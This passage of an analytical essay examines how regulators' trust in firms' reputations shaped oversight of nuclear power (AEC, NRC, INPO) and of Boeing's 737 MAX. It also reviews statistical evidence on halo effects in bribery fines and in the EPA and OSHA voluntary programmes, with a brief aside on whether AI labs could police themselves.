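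Safety therefore depended on the emergency cooling, and engineers had very little test data on it. The AEC was planning a test reactor in Idaho, but the project ran years late, partly because the agency moved money from safety research to the breeder programme.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real one. They heated the model electrically, let its water escape through a break, and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure held the coolant back, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The tests cast doubt on the calculations engineers had used to predict that emergency cooling would work, but they did not show that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in shape as well as size.

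The AEC tried to keep the test results from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Utilities were pressing for faster licences, and the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to back the breeder reactor. In June 1971 the agency published interim standards for emergency cooling before its own study was complete. When news of the tests got out, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a new campaign group, called the standards "operationally vague and meaningless". Scientists in the AEC's laboratories shared some of the group's doubts. The agency then held public hearings to settle the matter, which took 135 days over a year and a half, filled more than 22,000 pages and produced hostile headlines.

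The final rule made only small, though important, changes to the interim standards. The AEC's engineering judgement therefore held up fairly well, and Walker blames the damage on the agency's secrecy and haste, which made it easy to believe that it cared more about promoting nuclear power than about safety. In Morrison and White's model, a regulator with a middling reputation has the most reason to hide a failure. The AEC's experience suggests that hiding one carries a risk that the banks in their model did not face, since hundreds of scientists knew enough to contradict the agency.

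The AEC's reputation also suffered from disputes over hot water discharged into rivers, low-level radiation and a plan to bury waste in a Kansas salt mine that turned out to be unsuitable. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the agency's reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". By then even concessions did not help. When the agency proposed to cut permitted radiation releases about a hundredfold, critics doubted that it would enforce the new limits. Some of the distrust came from a wider distrust of the government during the Vietnam war. A student who had just heard an AEC scientist debate a critic said, "we can't believe him. He works for the government."

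### The split of 1974

James Schlesinger, who replaced Seaborg in 1971, told the industry that the AEC would no longer fight the industry's political battles and would act as a referee. Environmentalists welcomed the speech but kept attacking the agency for its double role, which one critic compared to a fox guarding a henhouse.

Distrust was only one of the reasons Congress abolished the AEC. It acted after the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, and Nixon wanted a separate licensing agency partly because he hoped it would approve reactors faster. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power could vote for the same law for opposite reasons. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the law's signing to 11 October 1974. A new energy research agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over promoting nuclear power, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975 to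 regulate it.

The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work. The main difference was that nobody above the safety staff had the job of promoting reactors. This is some evidence against the agency claim, because the AEC lost its reputation and was then abolished, but the government's power over reactors did not shrink. The NRC (2014) later credited separating regulation from promotion with "ensuring credible oversight", though an agency is likely to defend its own founding.

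Replacing the AEC with the NRC did not by itself make the regulator credible. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lit candle to look for air leaks, set fire to cable insulation and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary of a study, begun under the AEC, that had rated the risks of nuclear power as very small.

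### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted. But the containment held, and by one estimate only 14 or 15 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. The emergency cooling system that had caused so much trouble for the AEC worked properly once the operators let it run.

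The public mostly saw confusion, as officials and company experts contradicted each other for days about the danger. One survey found, for the first time, that more people opposed building new plants than supported it, though the public did not want to close the existing ones.

The NRC tightened its rules for every utility. It set new requirements for operators' training and working hours, put at least two resident inspectors at each site and made utilities plan evacuations. It also set up an office to study operating data, because similar malfunctions had happened at other plants and nobody had passed the information on. For almost a year it issued no new operating licences.

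One company's accident therefore harmed all the others. The same happened in 1986, when a reactor at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union exploded. American plants had a quite different design, with containment buildings that Chernobyl lacked, but an American industry spokesman still conceded, "We're in trouble." New York and Massachusetts refused to take part in evacuation planning for two new plants, and one of them, Shoreham on Long Island, never went into commercial service. Walker compares two reactors in New England to show how much had changed. Yankee Rowe's owners applied for a permit in 1956 and had an operating licence four years later without protest. Seabrook's owners applied in 1973 and got their licence in 1990, after lawsuits and angry demonstrations.

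Distrust also made it harder for the NRC to loosen its rules. In 1990 it tried to exempt from regulation materials that would expose a person to no more than 1 millirem of radiation a year, a hundredth of its new limit for the public. Citizens at its meetings called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges, and the commission gave up the plan. It could still tighten rules against the industry's wishes, as it did with a 1991 rule on maintenance. This is consistent with distrust bringing more rules but leaving officials less freedom.

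### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter government rules. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known account of INPO, is named for the utilities' motive, which was that each knew the worst-run plant in the country could ruin all of them.

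The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. At the time, INPO sent a team of about twenty people to inspect each of 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest were staff from other utilities who joined for that one visit. They spent two weeks analyzing plant data, two weeks on site and another week or two writing the report. They watched how people worked and avoided checklists, which INPO thought would encourage box-ticking.

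INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 leads to a shutdown, and INPO had last given one in the late 1980s. Once a year its president met the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out every grade, and anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others immediately. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, a grade that a former utility executive compared to an Academy Award.

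Utilities wanted good grades from INPO to save money as well as to avoid embarrassment. They insure their plants through a mutual company that they own together, which could see INPO's grades and charged lower premiums for plants with better ones. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and none had ever tried. INPO also matched industry salaries, which a government inspectorate usually cannot do, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

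INPO earned its authority at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems, including employees asleep at work. The utility's replies did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and sharper letters. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut. When the utility proposed a recovery plan, an INPO panel condemned it so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. The industry took this as proof of INPO's power, although the NRC, a government agency, had ordered the shutdown.

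### Did self-policing make reactors safer?

According to the Oil Spill Commission, automatic emergency shutdowns at nuclear plants became much less common over thirty years, and the rate of collective radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. The commission said only that INPO "does appear" to have helped. That caution is right, because every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC was also tightening its rules in the same years, and utilities had their own reasons to want plants to run without interruption. People care most about the chance of a meltdown, but meltdowns are too rare to count, and shutdowns are only an indirect measure of that chance.

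The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that INPO inspected some plants too leniently, and questioned whether a body funded by the industry could be impartial. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) argued that the NRC had left the industry to regulate itself. Its title came from an NRC official's complaint in 1987 that the agency had given in to pressure. Whether such leniency amounts to capture depends on how well the plants were running, which outsiders could not easily check.

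INPO kept its assessments secret from almost everyone except the utilities and the insurer, though it told the NRC about serious problems. The NRC also scored plant management, but the industry attacked the scores as arbitrary until the NRC suspended the programme in 1998. Executives accepted harsh marks given in private by people who ran plants, but fought milder ones from the government. The secrecy probably made managers more candid. But even if INPO made utilities more trustworthy, the public had no evidence for trusting them, which is the gap O'Neill describes.

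### Why few industries have copied it

People who want AI labs to police themselves often cite INPO, but its imitators are few and mostly weaker. The Oil Spill Commission wanted a version for offshore drilling but listed several obstacles. Reactors were few, stayed in one place and used a handful of known designs, while drilling rigs moved between sites and used varied, changing technology. Oil companies competed and feared that visiting inspectors would learn their secrets. They also worried that working together on safety would expose them to antitrust claims. Most utilities at the time of Three Mile Island had regional monopolies and little reason to keep secrets from each other. AI labs, which compete fiercely and guard their methods, look more like the oil companies.

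The oil industry also had a trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, that both wrote its safety standards and lobbied for it. One industry representative told the commission that the standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator". The commission insisted that any safety institute be independent of the association, but in 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the association.

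Competition may matter less than the commission's list implies. Rees found that the utilities were also fragmented before 1979, each an "island unto itself". They became cohesive after an accident frightened them, in an industry where the government already controlled every licence. Self-policing without that threat has a poor record. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission started a voluntary programme that let large investment banks assess their own risks. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

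INPO's record now helps to justify lighter government oversight. At an industry conference in March 2026, transcribed in the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, tied changes in its programmes to the high performance of the operating plants and to INPO's work. Its head of staff said that planned cuts to oversight largely reflected a long-term improvement in the industry. This is the firm claim applied to a whole industry. But the plants earned their record under the oversight that the NRC now wants to reduce, so the record cannot show how they will perform with less of it. The NRC also has motives besides the industry's standing. An executive order in 2025 required it to speed up licensing, and the government wants more electricity for data centres. Nieh denied that this compromised the agency's independence, saying "That's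 not pressure. That's purpose," but the AEC's leaders could have said the same in 1955, when their agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

Aviation took the opposite route from nuclear power, and the government handed part of its work to the industry. The FAA must certify that the design of each new model meets its rules, and then that each finished aircraft is fit to fly. The agency has never employed enough engineers to check everything itself, and for decades it appointed engineers at the manufacturers to approve technical data on its behalf. The manufacturers paid these engineers, who answered to the FAA for this work.

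A 2005 rule let the FAA authorise a whole company unit, with the company choosing and managing its members. Boeing's unit began work in 2009. Congress passed laws in 2012 and 2018 that encouraged the FAA to delegate more.

Boeing's reputation made the FAA's use of company engineers look safe. In 2011 the Oil Spill Commission praised the practice as a good example of government and industry sharing experts. It recalled that only a fifth of Americans were willing to fly in the 1950s, when there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year. By 1991 airlines operated ten to twenty times as many flights and had four or five accidents. Boeing had worked closely with the FAA to improve safety because it could not sell many aircraft if people were afraid to fly. The improvement was real, but it came from aircraft that Boeing had designed under the older arrangement.

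Boeing's reputation probably mattered less than the FAA's staff shortages, though. The FAA gave similar authority to dozens of other companies, and they can hardly all have been as well regarded as Boeing.

### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, software that pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

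The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames the Boeing 737 MAX crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency from its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, but its main criticisms of the plane's design were not in serious dispute by then.

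The House Transportation Committee thought that Boeing had avoided classifying MCAS as a safety-critical system, and that this kept the FAA from examining it more closely and requiring more pilot training, as Good Morning America reported. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid more training, because it had promised one airline $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed time in a simulator. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* summarises the committee's other main complaint, that Boeing employees did the FAA's work under a conflict of interest while FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists.

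It is less clear how much the FAA's delegation of authority to Boeing employees was to blame. One finding directly implicates it. A Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted MCAS activation, with a result he called catastrophic. Boeing employees with FAA authority knew about this, but the FAA did not. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the employees with this authority who replied had perceived possible undue pressure.

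But other facts point to deceit, which can defeat any regulator that relies on a firm's data. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA group that decides on pilot training. The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, said the certification system was "not broken" but could improve. An expert committee appointed by the transport secretary had also judged it sound. Delegation seems to have made the deceit easier by leaving fewer FAA engineers close enough to the design to notice it.

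### What other countries did

The country that designs an aircraft certifies it, and other countries normally accept most of that work after a limited review of their own. This avoids a lot of duplicate work, and it depends on the certifying regulator's reputation with regulators elsewhere.

China grounded its 737 MAX fleet on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. The FAA said publicly on 11 March that the aircraft was airworthy. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Britain, Australia and several others suspended flights on 12 March. Canada followed on 13 March, and the United States grounded the aircraft a few hours later. The FAA, the leading aviation regulator, was one of the last to act, and it explained that it had been waiting for data.

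Foreign regulators also did not rely on the FAA's judgment of the repair. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020. EASA reviewed the design itself, looking beyond MCAS, flew its own tests and gave approval in January 2021 with extra conditions. Boeing also agreed to develop a third source for the reading whose errors had triggered MCAS, as EASA had wanted. China did not lift its ban until December 2021, and its airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023. Trade and politics, as well as safety, may have influenced Chinese officials, but the European review is harder to explain by those motives because it ended only two months after the American one.

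Foreign governments reduced the FAA's influence by checking decisions they used to accept, though they could not cut its budget or change its powers. The FAA lost something like the conceptual power that Medicare took from the FDA over aducanumab.

### The 2020 law and what followed

In September 2020, House members of both parties introduced a bill to tighten the FAA's control over company employees who approve designs on the agency's behalf. The bill would partly undo decades of efforts to streamline approvals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House bill takes aim at FAA's delegation of oversight to Boeing* (2020). Congress passed a version that December. The law requires the FAA to approve each person a large manufacturer selects for this work and bars managers from interfering with it. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems to the FAA or face penalties. The law also ordered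 an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture.

Congress did not end delegation. Ending it would have required the FAA to hire a very large number of engineers, many from the companies it regulates.

The panel reported in February 2024 that some Boeing employees still feared retaliation for raising concerns. A few weeks earlier, a door plug had blown off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it, though nobody died. The FAA capped Boeing's production of the MAX at 38 a month, which hurt the company more directly than a fine would have.

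The FAA took over the final certification checks on individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and on those of the 787, another Boeing model, in 2022, after repeated quality problems. From September 2025, FAA and Boeing inspectors alternated weeks. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the two groups' findings were similar, and that the FAA therefore returned all the checks to Boeing in July 2026. By then the FAA had also raised the production cap to 47 a month.

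Having FAA and Boeing inspectors alternate weeks is a better basis for trust than reputation, because it compares their judgement on the same kind of aircraft. One weakness is that Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was comparing them and had every reason to be careful. The test also covered only the final check on each aircraft. A perfect inspector would still have passed every MAX with the fatal version of MCAS, because each one matched its approved design.

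The FAA certified the largest version, the MAX 10, in October 2026, years late. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, notes that the approval triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. These requirements, which Congress wrote into law in 2022, include the extra source of data that EASA had asked for out of distrust.

### Whose reputation failed

| Episode | Who lost trust | Main response |
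|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling dispute, 1971–74 | The regulator | A new agency with the same powers |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The utility, then its whole industry and the regulator | Tighter rules and industry self-policing |
| Peach Bottom, 1984–88 | One utility | A shutdown and new managers |
| 737 MAX crashes, 2018–20 | Boeing and the FAA | Closer control of delegated work, and separate reviews abroad |
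| Lost door panel, 2024 | Boeing | A limit on production |

Governments replaced the regulator only when the main complaint was that its duties conflicted. The FAA also had conflicting duties until 1996, when Congress removed its legal duty to promote aviation after a fatal crash in Florida but kept the agency. Nobody seriously tried to abolish the FAA in 2020, perhaps because it had no second function left to split off. When the problem was that the regulator couldn't see enough of what the firm was doing, legislators gave it more visibility into the firm.

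The FAA's treatment of Boeing is fairly good evidence that a firm's reputation affects how it is overseen, and better evidence than the original delegation. The FAA took away Boeing's authority to issue certificates while other manufacturers kept theirs, and gave it back as the FAA's opinion of Boeing's work improved. Boeing's aircraft had also become riskier, so the FAA may have been responding to defects. A regulator that responds to defects will usually act the same way as one that responds to reputation, unless a firm's reputation lags behind its conduct, as Boeing's did before 2018.

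A failure at one firm does not always harm its rivals. Three Mile Island set back every American utility with a reactor on order, while the 737 MAX crashes did no comparable harm to Airbus, Boeing's main competitor. Passengers and airlines could distinguish Airbus from Boeing and choose between them, but people living near a reactor had no such choice, and the NRC's licensing pause treated all utilities alike. This probably explains why utilities created INPO and aircraft makers created no equivalent. A company has much more reason to fund oversight of its competitors when the public and the regulator are likely to blame it for their failures than when those failures would bring it customers.

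## Statistical studies of how regulators treat firms they think well of

Researchers studying the history of a single firm such as Boeing can seldom separate the effects of its reputation and its conduct. Records on many firms can help, because some firms will have behaved alike but had different reputations.

Regulators seldom write down what they think of a firm, so data on their opinions are scarce. Researchers have instead used indirect measures of a firm's standing, such as a commercial rating, membership of an official scheme for good firms, or a manager's account of how inspectors behaved.

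### Lower fines for admired firms

American law forbids firms to bribe foreign officials. Prosecutors settle nearly all such cases by negotiation, and official guidelines give them wide discretion. They calculate a base fine from the details of the bribe, then multiply it by between 5% and 400% according to how blameworthy they judge the firm to be, based partly on its character.

*Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015) matched 101 of 271 cases against companies to a commercial rating of social responsibility. The rating company scored firms on about 60 indicators, such as charitable giving, pollution and staff pensions, and subtracted the concerns from the strengths. Most of these indicators have no bearing on whether a foreign subsidiary bribed an official.

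In the standard economic theory of punishment, a fine should cover the cost of enforcement plus an amount proportional to the harm, with a discount for firms that cooperate. Hong and Liskovich therefore controlled for the size of the bribe, the business it won, how many years the bribery lasted and other features of each case, and tested whether the rating still predicted the fine. Each extra point, which a firm could gain by introducing a notably strong pension plan, was associated with a fine about $2 million lower. The median fine was $5.2 million and the mean was $20.3 million.

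Hong and Liskovich found no consistent sign that highly rated firms paid smaller bribes or helped investigators more, either of which would have made their discount on fines fair. Highly rated firms tended to bribe in countries with a stronger rule of law, which could explain about $0.4 million of the gap in fines. Firms that gave more to political campaigns did not get lower fines, so political influence is an unlikely explanation. Prosecutors also used warmer language about highly rated firms in press releases. IBM, the only true repeat offender in the sample, was also its most highly rated firm.

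Hong and Liskovich call this a halo effect. Psychologists have used the term since the 1920s for letting a good impression of someone in one respect influence judgements about them in another. A prosecutor would be wrong, for example, to assume that a firm with good pensions paid a less harmful bribe.

### The revised estimate

Two more economists joined the project, and the paper changed its title, its sample and its method. Hong, Kubik and colleagues (2019), in *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility*, used 131 cases from 1989 to 2016, all against firms with American headquarters. They treated each fine as the result of a bargain:

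S = ½(1 + μp − μf)Z

Here Z is the fine that the guidelines suggest, μp is the share of it the government would expect to collect at trial after its legal costs, and μf is the share the firm would expect to avoid paying after its own legal costs. Suppose Z is 100, the government expects to collect 60, and the firm expects to pay 80. The two sides settle halfway, at 70. If jurors are likely to go easy on an admired firm, the government might expect only 40 and the firm might expect to pay 60, and the settlement falls to 50. The prosecutor accepts less because she expects jurors to think too well of the firm, though she does not do so herself.

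Hong and colleagues then divided each fine by the revenue the bribe had brought in. On average, each additional rating point was associated with a fine $6.6 million lower. Highly rated firms' bribes might still have been less harmful in ways that the case files did not record, so the researchers also used an instrument, a variable that affects the rating but should affect the fine only through the rating. They chose the length of the legal code in the firm's home state, adjusted for population. They reasoned that a state with more laws pushes its firms towards better conduct, and so towards better ratings, but has little influence over bribes paid abroad. This method gave a discount of $14.3 million per point, which they describe as 65%.

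| Study | Cases | Method | Discount per rating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Liskovich | 101 | Comparison of fines, holding the features of the bribe constant | About $2 million |
| Hong and colleagues | 131 | Comparison of fines relative to the revenue from the bribe | $6.6 million |
| Hong and colleagues | 131 | The same, with state legal codes as an instrument | $14.3 million |

The true discount is probably well below the largest figure. The 65% comes from a coefficient of −0.65 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a fall of about 48%, or roughly $10.5 million from the average fine of $22 million. The later paper also scores firms differently, comparing each with its industry in the same year. Judging by the spread of scores in the two samples, one point on its scale equals nearly two on the old one, which accounts for a good part of the rise from $2 million to $6.6 million.

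The main weakness of the last estimate is its instrument. Hong and colleagues think the instrument raised the figure because the ratings are a noisy measure of reputation, and noise makes any real effect look smaller. But states with long legal codes are also richer, pay their judges more and are less often in the South. Controlling for these differences did not shrink the estimate, though it became less precise. Firms in these states could still differ in other ways, such as having better lawyers or stricter head offices. The instrument also varies only between states, so it provides far less independent information than 131 separate cases would.

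Both papers leave out firms that prosecutors never charged. The average fined firm had a rating of about −1, compared with 0.1 for all rated firms. Prosecutors may be sparing admired firms from charges, in which case the fines understate the halo effect. Or highly rated firms may bribe less often, in which case the rating could help prosecutors decide which firms to investigate, even though it doesn't indicate how serious a discovered bribe was. The evidence that admired firms pay smaller fines is fairly good, since the result held up in a larger sample and with a new method, but how much smaller is still uncertain.

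### A programme for top performers

In 2000 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the National Environmental Performance Track, a scheme based on the idea that good firms deserve lighter treatment. A site could join if it had a clean legal record, a system for managing its effects on the environment, goals that went beyond the law and regular contact with its community. In return, the EPA gave it low priority for routine inspections, reduced some of its paperwork and publicly praised it as a top performer. The EPA hoped to use the inspections it saved on worse sites.

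Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, studied the scheme over several years, partly with EPA funding. They examined its admissions records, compared five members with five similar sites that had never applied, and surveyed a larger group of sites.

The program was easy to join, and the EPA admitted 783 of 1,044 applicants, often after helping them correct their forms. Among the roughly 200 applicants with data on toxic releases, those it admitted released less than those it turned away, so the screening did detect a real difference. That difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers weighted the releases by the risk to people nearby. The EPA did not compare applicants with sites that had not applied as part of the admission process, so it had no basis for calling its members the best in their industries.

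The survey received 678 replies. These are some of the average scores. A higher score means the site cared more about something or did it more often.

| Question | Sites that applied | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of government recognition | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Seeking the views of community or environmental groups | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Value of recognition as a top performer | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Value of exemption from inspections | 3.2 | 3.2 |

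Sites that applied wanted praise more than other sites did, but were no more eager to avoid inspection. About 58% of them belonged to at least one of six other voluntary programmes, compared with 16% of other sites. Coglianese and Nash call such sites "organizational extroverts" in *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?*, published in The Regulatory Review. Managers of similar sites that did not join also seemed to run them well, but considered good environmental management an ordinary part of the job and saw little reason to publicise it.

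Only 33% of the applicants and 21% of the other sites that received the survey replied. The low response rates probably make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is, since the quieter sites would also have been less likely to answer a survey. A bigger weakness is that the survey measured attitudes and self-reported conduct. Applicants said they went beyond the law in more areas than other sites did (4.7 of nine, against 3.4), but nobody checked this.

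### The inspector general's sample

The EPA's own inspector general did compare members with their industries. In the resulting report, EPA (2007) described a random sample of 40 members.

| Test | Sites with data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with environmental law | 35 | 22 beat their industry's average on every measure, and 13 were worse on at least one |
| Toxic releases in 2003 | 27 | 22 released less than their industry's average, and 5 released more |
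| Promises made on joining | 30 | 2 kept all of them, and most of the rest kept about half |

The EPA took these results as proof that its members led their peers. Coglianese and Nash replied that a site can be better than average without being a top performer. In many industries, a few very dirty plants raise the average enough that an ordinary plant beats it easily. Thirteen out of 35 is 37%, but with such a small sample, the true share among all members could plausibly have been anywhere from about a quarter to a little over half.

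The EPA explained the broken promises by saying it had encouraged members to set goals too ambitious to meet in full. This is a reasonable defence of the sites but not of the scheme, because outsiders could no longer tell ambitious members from unreliable ones.

The inspector general's findings on enforcement are more worrying. Five of the 40 sites, including two chemical plants, had not been inspected for at least five years, so the EPA was vouching for them without knowing whether they obeyed the law. Among all the scheme's members, one had faced 20 formal enforcement actions in five years, yet by August 2006 the EPA had not asked any member to leave over a violation. According to a 2003 planning document, self-auditing with independent audits "makes traditional inspections largely unnecessary for program members".

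In practice, most members did not escape inspection, because state governments carry out most inspections and only 11 of 57 states and territories gave members low priority. The scheme was also too small to free up many inspectors. It had 547 members when a new administrator ended it in 2009, while roughly 700,000 American sites needed environmental permits.

### Model workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run a similar scheme since 1982. Sites in its Voluntary Protection Programs need injury rates below their industry's average and a good safety system. OSHA exempts them from routine inspections but still inspects after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint. Coglianese and Nash found that the OSHA regions with usable records had approved between 83% and 99% of applicants.

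For *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), Congress's auditors at GAO examined a random sample of 184 member sites, along with every member site where a worker had died. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 member sites. OSHA let 17 of those sites stay in the programme until their next scheduled review. One of the 17 had three fatal accidents. Another received seven citations for serious violations connected with a death and kept the top grade, which OSHA reserves for sites that protect workers from fatal injury. Of the other 13 sites, five withdrew, OSHA put five on probation for a year, and three were still under investigation.

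The auditors also found that 12% of members had injury rates above their industry's average over three years. One reported 10 injuries a year per 100 workers, when its industry's average was 2.4. Some of these cases are probably due to chance, since 39% of members had 100 workers or fewer. A site with 50 workers in that industry would expect three or four injuries in three years, and two more would raise its rate by more than half. OSHA's head office failed to check that its regions had followed up.

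OSHA defended the programme by noting that members' injury rates were about half their industries' averages, but the members reported those rates themselves. The reported rates differed from what OSHA's staff found on site in 35% of the cases the auditors could compare. Some workers told the auditors that managers pressed them not to report injuries because the site's membership depended on a low rate. GAO also noted that OSHA had never compared members with similar sites outside the programme, so nobody knows whether membership made workplaces safer.

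Later audits found much the same. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) reported that 13% of the program's members had above-average injury rates or citations for breaking safety rules. OSHA's policy allowed members with high injury rates to stay for up to six years, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA's VPP controls are insufficient*. OSHA told the auditors that it was generally following its procedures but admitted some deficiencies. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs Require Better Information* (2017) found that OSHA could not reliably identify members where contractors' employees had died.

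By these figures, the great majority of members deserved their standing on paper, though the audits don't show how many non-members deserved it equally. The audits also show that OSHA was slow to withdraw its trust, even after a worker had died.

### Experienced applicants and welcome witnesses

Researchers can also look for favouritism in drug approval, because the dates are public. Mary Olson's 1997 study of FDA review times found that they depended on the applicant as well as the drug. The familiarity effect in Carpenter's model, in which the agency is more certain about firms it knows, could produce this pattern without favouritism.

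Experienced firms may also write better applications, and a reviewer who doesn't have to send an application back will finish sooner whatever she thinks of the firm. To isolate the effect of reputation, a researcher would need reviewers to judge the same application with and without the applicant's name. Journals do this with manuscripts, but a drug regulator could hardly hide who made the drug. The study of approvals close to FDA deadlines included a firm's experience only as a control variable.

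Reputation may also affect who helps to write the rules. Timothy Werner (2015) studied large American firms' access to Congress and found that those with better reputations for social responsibility were more likely to get it. His explanation is that politicians see less risk in being associated with such firms. This is some of the most direct evidence for the part of the firm claim about a role in making policy. But access doesn't guarantee influence, since lawmakers can listen to a firm and then vote against it. Firms that spend money on good works may also spend more on lobbyists, and a researcher has to separate the effects of the two.

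### Trust first, then escalate

A regulator's trust may also change how a firm behaves. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai examined this in *Trust and Compliance* (1994), using data on 410 Australian nursing homes that government inspectors rated against national standards of care. Compliance improved after inspections in which managers said the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy.

One possible reason is that people who feel trusted want to live up to it, while people who feel suspected become resentful and do the minimum. But good management could also explain the result, since well-run homes may both get friendlier inspections and be better at fixing faults. The compliance scores also came from inspectors, whose good opinion of a home could have raised its score. Randomly assigning inspectors to a trusting or suspicious manner would separate the effect of trust from that of good management,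 and having a second team score the homes without knowing about the earlier visits would remove the bias in scoring.

Braithwaite and Makkai recognised that a dishonest manager can exploit a trusting inspector, so they proposed that inspectors start with trust and escalate if a firm abuses it. This is the central rule of responsive regulation, a theory that Braithwaite had set out with the economist and lawyer Ian Ayres in 1992. Ayres and Braithwaite arranged a regulator's measures in a pyramid. At the base the regulator persuades and advises, and most firms never see anything else. Above that come warnings, then fines, then prosecution, and at the tip the loss of the firm's licence. The regulator moves up when a firm cheats and back down when it reforms. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works best when everyone knows the regulator can take away a firm's licence.

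The rule depends on the regulator finding out about abuse. Suppose a firm saves 10 by cheating once. If the regulator catches it, the firm loses its trusted status for good, and stricter treatment costs it 4 a year from the next year on. If the firm values each year at 90% of the one before, the total loss is 4 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 36, so cheating pays unless the chance of being caught is above 10/36, or about 28%. If the regulator instead ends the stricter treatment after three years, the loss is 4 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73), which is slightly less than 10, and cheating pays even if the regulator is certain to catch it.

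These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the American schemes were a weak version of the idea. The EPA and OSHA started with trust, as Braithwaite and Makkai recommend, but they exempted trusted sites from the routine inspections that might have revealed abuses and seldom punished the abuses that came to light. Sites kept their membership after a fatal accident because the regional offices did not escalate to tougher enforcement.

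Trusting firms until they betray that trust is also a poor rule when the first betrayal could be a disaster. A nursing home that neglects its residents does serious harm, but an inspector can usually step in before the harm spreads. The FAA did not learn that Boeing's pilots had misled it until two airliners had crashed. A regulator that faces possible harm on that scale needs some checks even on firms it has never had reason to suspect.

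### Useful information or a halo

Whether a firm's reputation informs regulators or misleads them seems to depend heavily on what the reputation is for. A rating based on pensions and charity did not predict the size of a firm's bribes, yet prosecutors seem to have rewarded firms that scored well on it. Membership of the EPA's scheme was somewhat associated with lower pollution, but more strongly with an interest in publicity. Members of OSHA's scheme had low injury rates, which are what OSHA wants to know about, but OSHA relied on the members to report them honestly.

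Even accurate information about firms' reputations may save less effort than its supporters expect. For example, a regulator might oversee 1,000 plants, trust 200 of them, and be able to inspect 100 a year. If 10% of the trusted plants and 20% of the others have a serious fault, random inspection will find 18 faults on average, and skipping the trusted plants will raise that only to 20. The 20 faulty plants among the trusted ones will never be inspected, and their number will soon grow if managers become careless once they know that nobody is coming. With the same fault rates, the gain is larger when the regulator trusts half of all plants, at 20 faults against 15, but half the industry then goes uninspected.

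A regulator can test whether its trust in certain firms is deserved by continuing to inspect a few of them at random. If faults are as common at these firms as at others, the trust came from a halo effect. Neither American agency set up such a comparison, although both had hundreds of members and it would have cost little.

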